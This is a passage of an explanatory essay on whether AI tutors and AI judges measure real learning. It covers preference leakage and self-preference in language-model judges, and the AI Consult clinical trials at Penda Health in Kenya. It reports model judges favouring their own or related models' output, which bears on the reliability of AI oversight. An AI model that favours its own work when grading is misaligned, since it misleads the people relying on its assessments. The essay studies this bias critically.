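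The algorithm's marks correlated with the average of the two raters' marks at only 0.22. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest from this correlation that the two kinds of mark might be interchangeable, but it is far too low for that. The two raters' marks correlated at only 0.26 with each other, so no measure could have matched their average very closely. Even after a standard correction for this noise, the correlation with the algorithm is only about 0.35. Yilmaz and colleagues also note that both kinds of mark concentrate on how students handle the instruments, and that a student could handle them correctly and still leave too much tumour behind.

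Two reviews that pool such trials do not settle which kind of teacher is better. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* found that AI coaching did no worse than expert teaching on the experts' rating scale, but was not consistently better. It also describes a trial by Giglio and others in which an expert who used the AI's data to tailor feedback got better results than either the AI alone or an expert who read out the AI's script. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* found no significant difference across the few trials it could combine, but cautioned against concluding that the two are equally effective. Results on the ICEMS score varied too much between studies for a single average to mean much.

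### Practising with a language model

Exercises with a definite answer avoid the problem of who marks them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was no longer available, and their scores with it overestimated what they could do alone. People who tried harder to reason for themselves gained more ability.

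People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, for instance because they find the puzzles harder. Wu and colleagues experimentally varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was lower. But they didn't assign who asked, so comparing people who asked with people who didn't gives weaker evidence that the help itself caused the harm.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites similar findings from studies in several fields, in which people who had practised with unrestricted help from a language model later did worse on unaided tests than people who had practised without it. The surgical students received criticism of their own attempts, whereas a language model will often just give the answer. This may be why the students improved, at least on some measures, while people who could ask for solutions did worse.

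Writing has no answer key, so a trial of writing practice needs judges. Researchers could use the model that taught the participants to grade what they later write without help, and have the same pieces graded by human readers who don't know what each participant practised with.

### A test that separates learning from agreement

A stronger experiment would need an untaught group, a second answer key, and enough test items on which the teacher is known to be wrong. The untaught group should take the same tests and spend as long studying other material as the taught group spends on its lessons. For the grandmasters, that material could be equally surprising moves unrelated to the concepts in the test. Any general benefit from learning to expect surprising moves would then appear in both groups.

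The second answer key has to come from a source other than the teacher. For chess, researchers could use endgame tablebases to find positions that an engine gets wrong when it plays without the tablebases. For surgery, they could use the simulator's record of tumour removed, healthy tissue lost and bleeding, and include operations in which the coach's usual advice makes the result worse. The lessons also have to cover the kinds of case that the teacher gets wrong, because otherwise the pupils have no chance to learn its mistakes.

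The scan-reading doctor from earlier shows why the items with a wrong teacher matter so much. She starts at 60 per cent accuracy, and her AI teacher is right on 90 per cent of scans. Compare what happens if she follows it blindly half the time with what happens if she learns to recognise most of its mistakes:

| | Blind follower | Selective learner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI is right | 60 → 80% | 60 → 80% |
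| Accuracy where the AI is wrong | 60 → 30% | 60 → 57% |
| Gain when the AI marks her | 21 points | 18.3 points |
| True gain | 15 points | 17.7 points |

The blind follower scores higher when the AI marks the test, although the selective learner is the better doctor. The two give the same answers on every scan that the AI reads correctly, so they can be distinguished only on scans that it misreads. An ordinary test of 100 scans would contain about ten of those, and the blind follower would get three more of them wrong than before, which could easily be bad luck. With 50 such scans, she would get 15 more wrong. Researchers can deliberately include that many, then weight the two kinds of scan by how often each occurs in practice to get the true gain as well.

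## Whether language models favour work that learned from them

Researchers can train two identical copies of a language model on different teacher models' answers and then have both teachers judge both pupils. If each teacher rates its own pupil higher than the other teacher does, the pupils have picked up something that their own teacher rates more highly. Researchers can't run the same comparison on people, because they can't teach one person twice from the same starting point.

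### How a model judge works

A model judge works from a prompt that contains the task, the work to assess and usually a rubric (a list of criteria for good work). It scores or labels each piece, or picks the better of two. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as judges of short medical answers. Their prompt told each model to act as an expert medical evaluator, gave it the physicians' own criteria for "correct" and "incorrect", and allowed it to abstain. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the consensus of ten physicians on 87.8 per cent of answers, while a single physician agreed with the other nine on 88.3 per cent.

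How an evaluation is set up can change its result. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short lists of keywords generally worked better than detailed guidelines when models rated several aspects of an essay separately. In pairwise comparisons, the order of the two texts can matter more than their content. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined 27 runs of such comparisons and found that models chose the first text 11 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders or randomise the order.

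Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) obtained some of the verdicts in *Preference Leakage* by prompting the judge model to solve the question itself and then compare both answers with its own. This may help the model spot mistakes, but it also means that answers are judged partly on whether they agree with the model's own.

### One pupil for each teacher

Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for a judge model overrating a student model because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. They count the judge and the data generator as related if they are the same model, if one was made by further training the other or by training on its output, or if both belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

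For the main experiment, Li and colleagues sent 30,000 prompts to each of three teacher models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B. They then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with each copy learning to reproduce one teacher's answers. They started from versions that had not gone through instruction training, because that stage might have included text from another model. Pairs of these student models then answered the same test questions, 500 from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers judged which answer in each pair was better.

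The leakage score compares how often a pupil wins when its own teacher judges with how often it wins on average across the two teachers:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA} - \bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A} + \frac{w_{BB} - \bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right)$$

Here $w_{AA}$ is pupil A's win rate when teacher A judges, $\bar{w}_A$ is the average of its win rates under both teachers, and the other two terms are the equivalents for pupil B and teacher B. On AlpacaEval, the Mistral model trained by GPT-4o beat the one trained by Gemini in 55.1 per cent of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8 per cent when Gemini judged. Its average win rate is 45.95 per cent, and its win rate under GPT-4o is about 20 per cent higher than that. The same calculation for Gemini's pupil gives about 17 per cent, so the leakage score, the average of the two, is 18.4 per cent. When there are no ties and the pupils are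 closely matched, the score nearly equals the difference in percentage points between a pupil's win rates under the two judges, which is 18.3 here.

Both judges read the same answers, so the pupils' true quality cancels out and the score measures only the judges' disagreement, not which judge is wrong. The table gives averages over the two benchmarks, in per cent, and includes later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

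| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B pupils | Qwen 2.5 14B pupils |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| LLaMA and Claude | −3.5 | 0.9 |

Leakage is common but not universal, and all three pairs that include Gemini show it. Li and colleagues also had three people compare the pupils' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own pupils most relative to the people's majority verdicts, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. The size of the leakage depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers rewrote it, the Arena-Hard leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral pupils rose from 28.7 to 38.7 per cent.

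Smaller student models generally produced more leakage. Among Qwen 3 models, the leakage score averaged about 31 per cent for the two smallest and about 25 per cent for the three largest. Li and colleagues suggest that small models can learn little beyond the features that recur across answers, such as format. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The trend is also uneven, since the third smallest of the five Qwen 2.5 models had the highest score in that family.

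Leakage also varied with the kind of question. It was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, where several different answers can be acceptable. Style doesn't change whether a sum is correct. But when two essays are about equally good, the judge still has to choose one, and may choose the one with a familiar layout or tone.

### What the pupils picked up

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify answers from their own student models, the judges did no better than guessing. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three teachers had trained the student 82 per cent of the time.

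To identify those traces, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent without the original style and to 9.8 per cent without the original format. For LLaMA and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8 to about 14.5 per cent in either case. Style and format therefore explain a good part of the effect. The rewriting model may also have added some of its own style to every answer, which would blur differences it was meant to preserve.

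Li and colleagues also varied how the pupils learned. All the figures below are for Mistral pupils whose original teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini.

| What the pupil learned from | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6 |
| Answers by an earlier pupil of the judge | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Answers by another model in the judge's series | 8.9 |
| Answers by a model from a different series in the same family | 2.8 |
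| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2 |
| Four example answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7 |

Leakage hardly weakened when it passed through an intermediate pupil. By analogy, someone who learned from a colleague who had learned from an AI might also pick up what that AI overrates. Leakage was much weaker when the teacher supplied only verdicts, and four examples in the prompt produced none. When the researchers mixed a teacher's answers with human-written text or other models' answers, leakage rose with the teacher's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

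The effect on a public ranking was modest. AlpacaEval ranks models by GPT-4's judgments, while LMArena ranks them by people's votes. Among the 41 models that appear in both, Vicuna models, which learned from GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. This is weak evidence because Vicuna comes in only three sizes and the two sites use different questions.

### Favouritism or better answers

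A model acting as a judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. To separate the two explanations, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a model gives its own answers. The reference came from a panel of other models, so the method can't detect a preference that the panel shares.

Questions with known answers don't have this problem. For *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the answer key. The same models also took the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers their true accuracy and a measure of how alike they were:

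$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for independent models with the same accuracies. The measure is 0 for independent models and higher for models that make the same mistakes.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen 2.5 72B, for instance, passed 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from LLaMA 3.1 70B. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 41 per cent of questions correctly and LLaMA 3.1 70B answered 51 per cent correctly.

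Multiple-choice answers have no style, so this measure of similarity reflects the content of the models' answers, and shared mistakes probably explain part of the higher marks. Similar models may also write in similar ways, and the study does not completely separate the effect of shared mistakes from that of similar writing.

Some apparent self-preference doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise a good solution to it either. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge model had answered wrongly or less well than a competitor, and measured how often it still voted for its own answer. As a control, they replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. Across 37,448 comparisons, subtracting the control votes left only 10.4 per cent of the measured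 self-preference.

A judge that is more lenient towards its own mistakes than towards other wrong answers could inflate a gain in people's scores, whereas equal leniency towards all wrong answers would not. Some judges clearly preferred their own answers. On a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62 per cent of the time, 19 points more than for other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

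Philipp and colleagues looked for the same bias in medical answers too short to have much style. They compared each judge's marks with the average marks that judges from other families gave the same answers. Four of five judges marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher, and in five of six cases a judge also favoured a model from its own family. But the calculation does not subtract general leniency, so a judge that is lenient with every model would produce the same pattern. Any difference left after subtracting it could come from medical errors that the judge shares with the model that wrote the answer.

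In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not affect the comparison. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false. So a study that uses a model judge should hide from the judge which people trained with that model.

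### Job applications and other work written with AI

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested language models as judges of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person's career, one written by the applicant and one by the model itself.

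Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67 to 82 per cent for the larger models after controlling for writing quality. Each figure is the difference between two probabilities, so 82 per cent means that the model picked its own version in about 91 of 100 pairs and the applicant's in 9. The preference shrank but mostly remained when the models only polished the applicant's summary, which is closer to the way many people use them.

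Some of this preference is probably deserved. The shortest human summary had three words, while the models were told to write between about 32 and 84. Xu and colleagues controlled for length and many other features, but these controls may miss part of what makes a summary good. They also asked people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. The models consistently chose their own version even in pairs where the raters preferred the applicant's. That is better evidence of bias, though it rests on three raters and 30 pairs for each comparison.

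A model that prefers model-written text does not necessarily prefer its own. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products and papers, and later of films. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, reanalysed the published results for five models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. A model picked its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal would predict, and the 95 per cent interval included zero. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. If newer models still share this preference, a second model judge will overrate the same work as the first.

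This preference is much weaker when the judges also see facts about the applicant. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models rate them from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letters, the most favoured writer scored 0.45 points above average and the least favoured 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. From CVs alone, the judges rated the better-qualified half of the candidates 2.25 points higher than the rest. Even so, in the worst combination of writing models, the choice of model alone pushed about two of 25 well-qualified candidates out of the top half.

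Judges gave the most credit to letters that stayed close to the job advertisement. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that letters on the job site Freelancer that engaged with the job description also got more replies from human employers, so the judges' preference isn't arbitrary. If a model teaches applicants to read the advertisement carefully, a higher mark can reflect better letters.

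Evidence from reviews of academic papers is mixed. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models gave papers by people higher scores as another model polished more of the text without changing the results. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared real peer reviews and found that reviewers who appeared to have used a model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers written with a model's help 0.63 points higher. The larger increase could reflect favouritism, or the tendency of reviews written with a model's help to cluster around middling scores. Papers written with help had lower ratings to begin with, so pulling every score towards the middle would raise them most.

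Human readers are biased too. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites a study by Awuah and others in which people assessing job applications marked down letters that looked as if ChatGPT had helped to write them. If model judges overrate AI-assisted text and human readers underrate it, the gap between their marks will be larger than the models' bias.

### From trained networks to people

None of these experiments had people learn from a model and then write without it, so their results don't automatically apply to human learners. The student models in the leakage study went through 30,000 answers three times in training, and their own answers took on the teacher's habits. People read far less and copy far less exactly. Most also have their own habits and learn from other sources.

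A chatbot that comments on a draft is closer to the teacher that supplied only verdicts, where leakage was about 5 per cent, though a chatbot can also suggest wording. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their own writing after feedback from an AI. Their drafts improved by about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 5, and they added 7 to 15 words on average. Changes this small leave little room for a new style, even with the AI's help. The effect on what people later write alone is likely to be even smaller, unless they practise with the model for months.

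When people can paste in a model's text, their work contains the model's own style, so the large preferences in the résumé studies apply to them directly. Using an AI judge may also encourage pasting. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, people who knew that an AI would assess them used outside help twice as often as people who expected a human.

Language models may still give undeserved marks for a few habits that people can easily learn. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models marked down essays with informal or non-native phrasing, while the same changes hardly affected marks in mathematics, where most answers scored near the top. Someone who learns standard phrasing from a chatbot could get a better mark for the same argument. That would count as a real gain only if the essay was meant to test English rather than the argument.

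People may also pick up a model's opinions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models instructed to improve posts without changing their meaning still shifted the posts' positions, and the shift correlated moderately with the opinions the models expressed when asked directly. A model judge may then give a writer credit for a view that the two now share.

Preference for a familiar style should largely disappear when a judge sees only a decision, such as a forecast of 70 per cent or a choice between two drugs, because a decision has no layout or tone. Credit for shared mistakes doesn't depend on style. It should carry over most directly from networks to people, because it requires only that people believe what the model told them. Clinical notes lie between essays and bare decisions. A judge that reads a doctor's reasoning as well as her choice can be swayed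 both by the wording and by a mistake it shares with her.

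## Kenyan clinics: one AI tool scored by models, physicians and patient outcomes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship rather than a medical degree. Since early 2025, some of these clinicians have used AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. Researchers have measured its effect using scores from language models and physicians, and data on patients' later health.

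AI Consult runs whenever a clinician moves on from one part of the electronic record, such as the history, the tests ordered or the diagnosis. GPT-4o receives everything written so far, with instructions about local diseases and Kenyan guidelines, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, though the decision remains theirs. In one visit, a clinician prescribed metronidazole to a toddler with diarrhoea. The tool returned a red alert because the stool test had found no parasites, and the clinician removed the drug.

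For clinicians without access, a version of the tool ran the same checks and stored the results without showing them, so researchers could see which alerts these clinicians would have received.

### The 2025 study and its three graders

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic would get it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits with the tool, while the paper gives 20,589, so the higher total probably comes from two swapped digits.

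OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know that the study concerned an AI tool. They read each record and scored the history and examination, the investigations, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, then graded all the visits with the same instructions. The table shows what percentage lower the error rate was with the tool after the first month of familiarisation.

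| Area | Physicians (95% interval) | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8 (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Investigations | 10.3 (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0 (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4 | 16.4 |
| Treatment | 12.7 (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5 | 19.1 |

All three graders found fewer errors with the tool in every area. The models' grades showed much larger reductions than the physicians' grades for history and treatment, but not for investigations or diagnosis. The models may have given undeserved credit for work that followed the tool's advice, or the physicians may have graded so inconsistently that they missed part of a real improvement.

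### What inconsistent grading does to the result

The gap for history arises mostly because GPT-4.1 found history errors in fewer visits than the physicians did. The physicians found them in about 28 per cent of visits without the tool and 19 per cent with it, while the paper's regression results imply roughly 17 and 9 per cent for GPT-4.1. Both rates fell by eight or nine percentage points, which is a larger fraction of GPT-4.1's lower starting rate.

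Random mistakes in grading can produce this kind of difference. Suppose a grader wrongly marks a share $f$ of sound visits as errors, and marks a share $m$ of all visits without the tool as errors. If the tool doesn't change how the grader marks, then

$$\text{measured reduction} = \text{true reduction} \times \left(1 - \frac{f}{m}\right)$$

If raters miss real errors at random, the percentage reduction stays the same, because the error count shrinks by the same proportion in both groups. False alarms change the percentage because they add supposed errors that the tool can't remove.

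For treatment, the models' and physicians' ratings also differ on the number of errors avoided. The error rate in the physicians' ratings fell from about 57 to 49 per cent, a drop of 7 points, while the rate in GPT-4.1's ratings fell by roughly 11 points. Inconsistent grading could explain this difference too. Suppose that 69 per cent of treatment plans written without the tool contained a real error, and that the tool reduced such errors by 21.5 per cent, the reduction found in GPT-4.1's ratings. Physicians who caught 72 per cent of the real errors and wrongly marked 23 per cent of the sound plans would report a reduction of about 13 per cent.

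Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about what the invented figures imply for physicians that inconsistent. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other, at 0.35. If graders make their mistakes independently, GPT-4.1's grades tracked the real errors about one and a half times as closely as a physician's did. The drop in GPT-4.1's grades was also about one and a half times as large, as expected if this is right.

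But the same reasoning fails for diagnosis. The physicians agreed with each other about as poorly there, at 0.23, and both models again agreed with the physicians better than the physicians agreed with each other. Yet the models' ratings showed no more diagnostic errors avoided per 100 visits than the physicians' ratings did.

### Credit for following the tool

The models may have favoured records written with AI Consult for several reasons. The models come from the same developer as GPT-4o, and the leakage experiments found that a judge can overrate work produced by learning from a related model. The records were also longer. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Korom and colleagues raise Goodhart's law as a possible reason why the effects were larger in the models' scores.

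They add that the models agreed with physicians better than physicians agreed with each other, and suggest that model ratings could therefore replace some human grading if physicians check a subset. But high overall agreement does little to rule out favouritism towards the tool. The reduction in treatment errors is larger in GPT-4.1's ratings than in the physicians', by about 4 visits in every 100. GPT-4.1 could have produced that gap by being too lenient on 4 per cent of the visits with the tool and on none of the others, and its overall agreement with physicians would hardly have changed.

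The instructions for grading also resemble the instructions for the tool. AI Consult's prompt tells GPT-4o to look for an arm measurement in young children, to give a red alert if the clinician hasn't listed an evident diagnosis such as anaemia or malnutrition, and to treat unnecessary antibiotics as a serious fault. The grading form tells graders to expect the same arm measurement, lists malnutrition as an example of a missing diagnosis, and puts unjustified antibiotics in the lowest score for treatment. These are sensible things to check, but the physicians used the form too, so their marks partly measure whether clinicians did what the tool had prompted one group to do, as in the school studies that Slavin and Madden collected. This could make all three graders' results too favourable to the tool.

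The history score depends most on the record, because it measures how thoroughly the clinician documented the history and examination. A clinician who asks about travel but doesn't write it down gets the same mark as one who never asked. The tool may therefore have improved the notes more than the consultations. However, visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which suggests that more changed than the wording of the notes.

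The treatment gap also depends on how the analysis handles clinicians who saw many patients. The table gives the percentage reduction in treatment errors from three analyses in the paper.

| Analysis | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of visits | 12.7 | 21.5 | 19.1 |
| Adjusted for clinic and patient, every visit counting equally | 12.5 | 19.9 | 17.3 |
| Same adjustment, with less weight for each extra visit by one clinician | 12.2 | 12.8 | 11.7 |

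The gap disappears in the last row, so the extra improvement in the models' scores seems to come mainly from a small number of busy clinicians. Neither favouritism nor inconsistent grading alone predicts this. The gap for history remains in all three analyses, at 25 per cent for physicians and about 40 per cent for the models in the last one, but the models' lower count of errors explains much of it.

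Researchers could start to separate the two explanations by comparing the models' scores with the physicians' only on visits that both had graded. For each visit, they would subtract the physicians' average score from the model's, and compare this difference between the two groups of clinicians. Physicians' random mistakes would mostly cancel out in the averages. If the model's scores were higher than the physicians' mainly for clinicians with the tool, that would be evidence of favouritism.

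Having five or more physicians grade each visit would also help, because a majority verdict would contain fewer random mistakes. If inconsistency caused the gap, the reduction measured by physicians should then rise towards the one measured by the models. A model from another developer could grade the records after someone had reduced them to plain lists of findings, tests and drugs, which would remove differences in wording and length. Recordings of the consultations could show whether the clinician really asked the questions or examined the patient as the note describes, which none of these checks can do.

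### Did the clinicians learn?

Korom and colleagues report that the tool also taught clinicians to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. At the start of the study, clinicians with the tool received a red first alert in at least one area in 45 per cent of visits, and by the end this had fallen to 35 per cent. Among clinicians with the silent version, the share stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. OpenAI says the fall confirms what clinicians had said in a survey, where some called AI Consult a learning tool.

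The silent version makes this a good comparison because a change in the patients or in GPT-4o would have affected both groups. Something about having the tool therefore probably caused the fall. The first alert on treatment also comes before any advice about the treatment, so a clinician can't improve that first result just by following the tool's advice.

However, the clinicians learned from GPT-4o's feedback and were also measured by it, and they had a reason to avoid its red alerts. Penda tracked how often each clinician ended a visit with a red alert unresolved, and told them their figure and how they ranked among their colleagues. Managers praised those who used the tool well, and colleagues coached the rest. The simplest way for clinicians to improve their figure was to avoid triggering red alerts at all. The share of visits that ended in red fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent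 with the tool, and stayed at about 40 per cent without it. Penda's coaching sessions also used real cases, so some of the learning may have come from colleagues.

The timing of the checks suggests another explanation. The tool checks a note as soon as the clinician leaves that part of the record, even if the note is half written, and missing details can trigger a red alert. Clinicians who see these alerts may learn to finish the note first, while those with the silent version don't see them and have no reason to change. First alerts would then turn red less often even if patients received the same care as before.

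The physicians' grades provide a partial check on the alerts. This table shows how often physicians found an error, in per cent, by the colour of the tool's last alert in that area.

| Area | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3 | 22.7 | 14.5 |
| Investigations | 29.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Diagnosis | 46.2 | 35.3 | 20.5 |
| Treatment | 68.1 | 54.0 | 33.6 |

Physicians were more likely to find an error in history, diagnosis or treatment when the alert was red, but for investigations the alert's colour doesn't indicate whether they would find one. The table uses last alerts, while the learning claim uses first alerts, which may differ in accuracy. Even where red alerts and errors tend to occur in the same visits, a clinician who learns to avoid red alerts may not make fewer mistakes.

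Even if the pattern holds for first alerts, the paper overstates the benefit. First red alerts for treatment fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points, and Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians avoided an important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients. They count every red alert as an error and every other alert as no error. Based on the physicians' marks, moving 100 visits from red to yellow would avoid about 14 errors, and moving them from red to green would avoid about 34. At those rates, clinicians would have avoided one error for every 20 to 70 patients.

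A direct test of whether clinicians learned from the tool would take it away from those who had used it for several months, and have physicians compare those clinicians' unaided work with that of clinicians who never had it. The 2025 study measured aided work throughout.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients who visited between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no role in the study.

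Six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. The physicians did not know which clinicians had used AI, according to NIHR Biomedical Research Centre: Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Their ratings support the physicians' results from 2025 and come from a different panel, which OpenAI did not select.

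But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o may have written some of what the panel rated. A copied treatment plan can still help the patient if the clinician carries it out, but copying a sentence about the history may improve only the note.

Measures of particular decisions showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, clinicians made the correct decision about antibiotics, including the decision to withhold them, for 42 per cent with the tool and 46 per cent without it. Clinicians diagnosed malnutrition in children and new cases of high blood pressure at similar rates with and without the tool. The antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients and is compatible with a large effect in either direction, so it doesn't contradict the panel's ratings.

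The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. This is some reassurance that clinicians were not learning many serious mistakes from the alerts, but the figures do not cover mistakes that the tool missed. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent, so it had less effect on patients than it might have had.

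### More failures, but lower odds

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, death, and any missed diagnoses or inappropriate prescriptions that were discovered. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two panel members reviewed each reported event without knowing the clinician's group or seeing the tool's output. Parts of the definition require medical judgement, but GPT-4o was not used to decide whether treatment had failed, so the outcome is an independent ground truth.

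Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. The table combines these real patient numbers with invented failure counts.

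| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) |
| Pipeline | 9 of 585 (1.5%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Both together | 25 of 986 (2.5%) | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) |

In this example the tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Something similar probably happened in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. These estimates are not fully independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average across clinics. The adjustment also reduces the influence of clinicians who saw many patients. One or two of these clinicians with unusually high failure rates could have raised the raw figure.

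The adjusted result is the better estimate because it comes closer to comparing patients at the same clinic, but it is still uncertain. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that it was not statistically significant. Readers could easily take this to mean that fewer patients had treatment failures, when the count was slightly higher with the tool.

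### What so rare an outcome can show

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1. The interval just excludes an effect that large, as well as an increase in the odds of more than 8 per cent. Any effect between those limits remains possible, including none at all or a reduction of a third.

If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13 per cent, about the same as the reduction in treatment errors that the physicians found in 2025, failures would fall from 2 per cent to 1.74 per cent. With the researchers' own allowance for patients who share a clinician, a trial of this size would have only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting that drop. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance would need about 128,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about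 139,000 patients.

The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network and with a new randomisation, so some clinicians in its control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. They may still have been applying what they learned from it.

Treatment failure also doesn't capture many of the errors that graders count. In 2025, the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, but only about one trial patient in fifty had a treatment failure. The definitions differ, but most patients in primary care have minor illnesses and recover even after a poor decision. Someone who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually be well within two weeks, and any contribution to antibiotic resistance won't appear in that patient's results.

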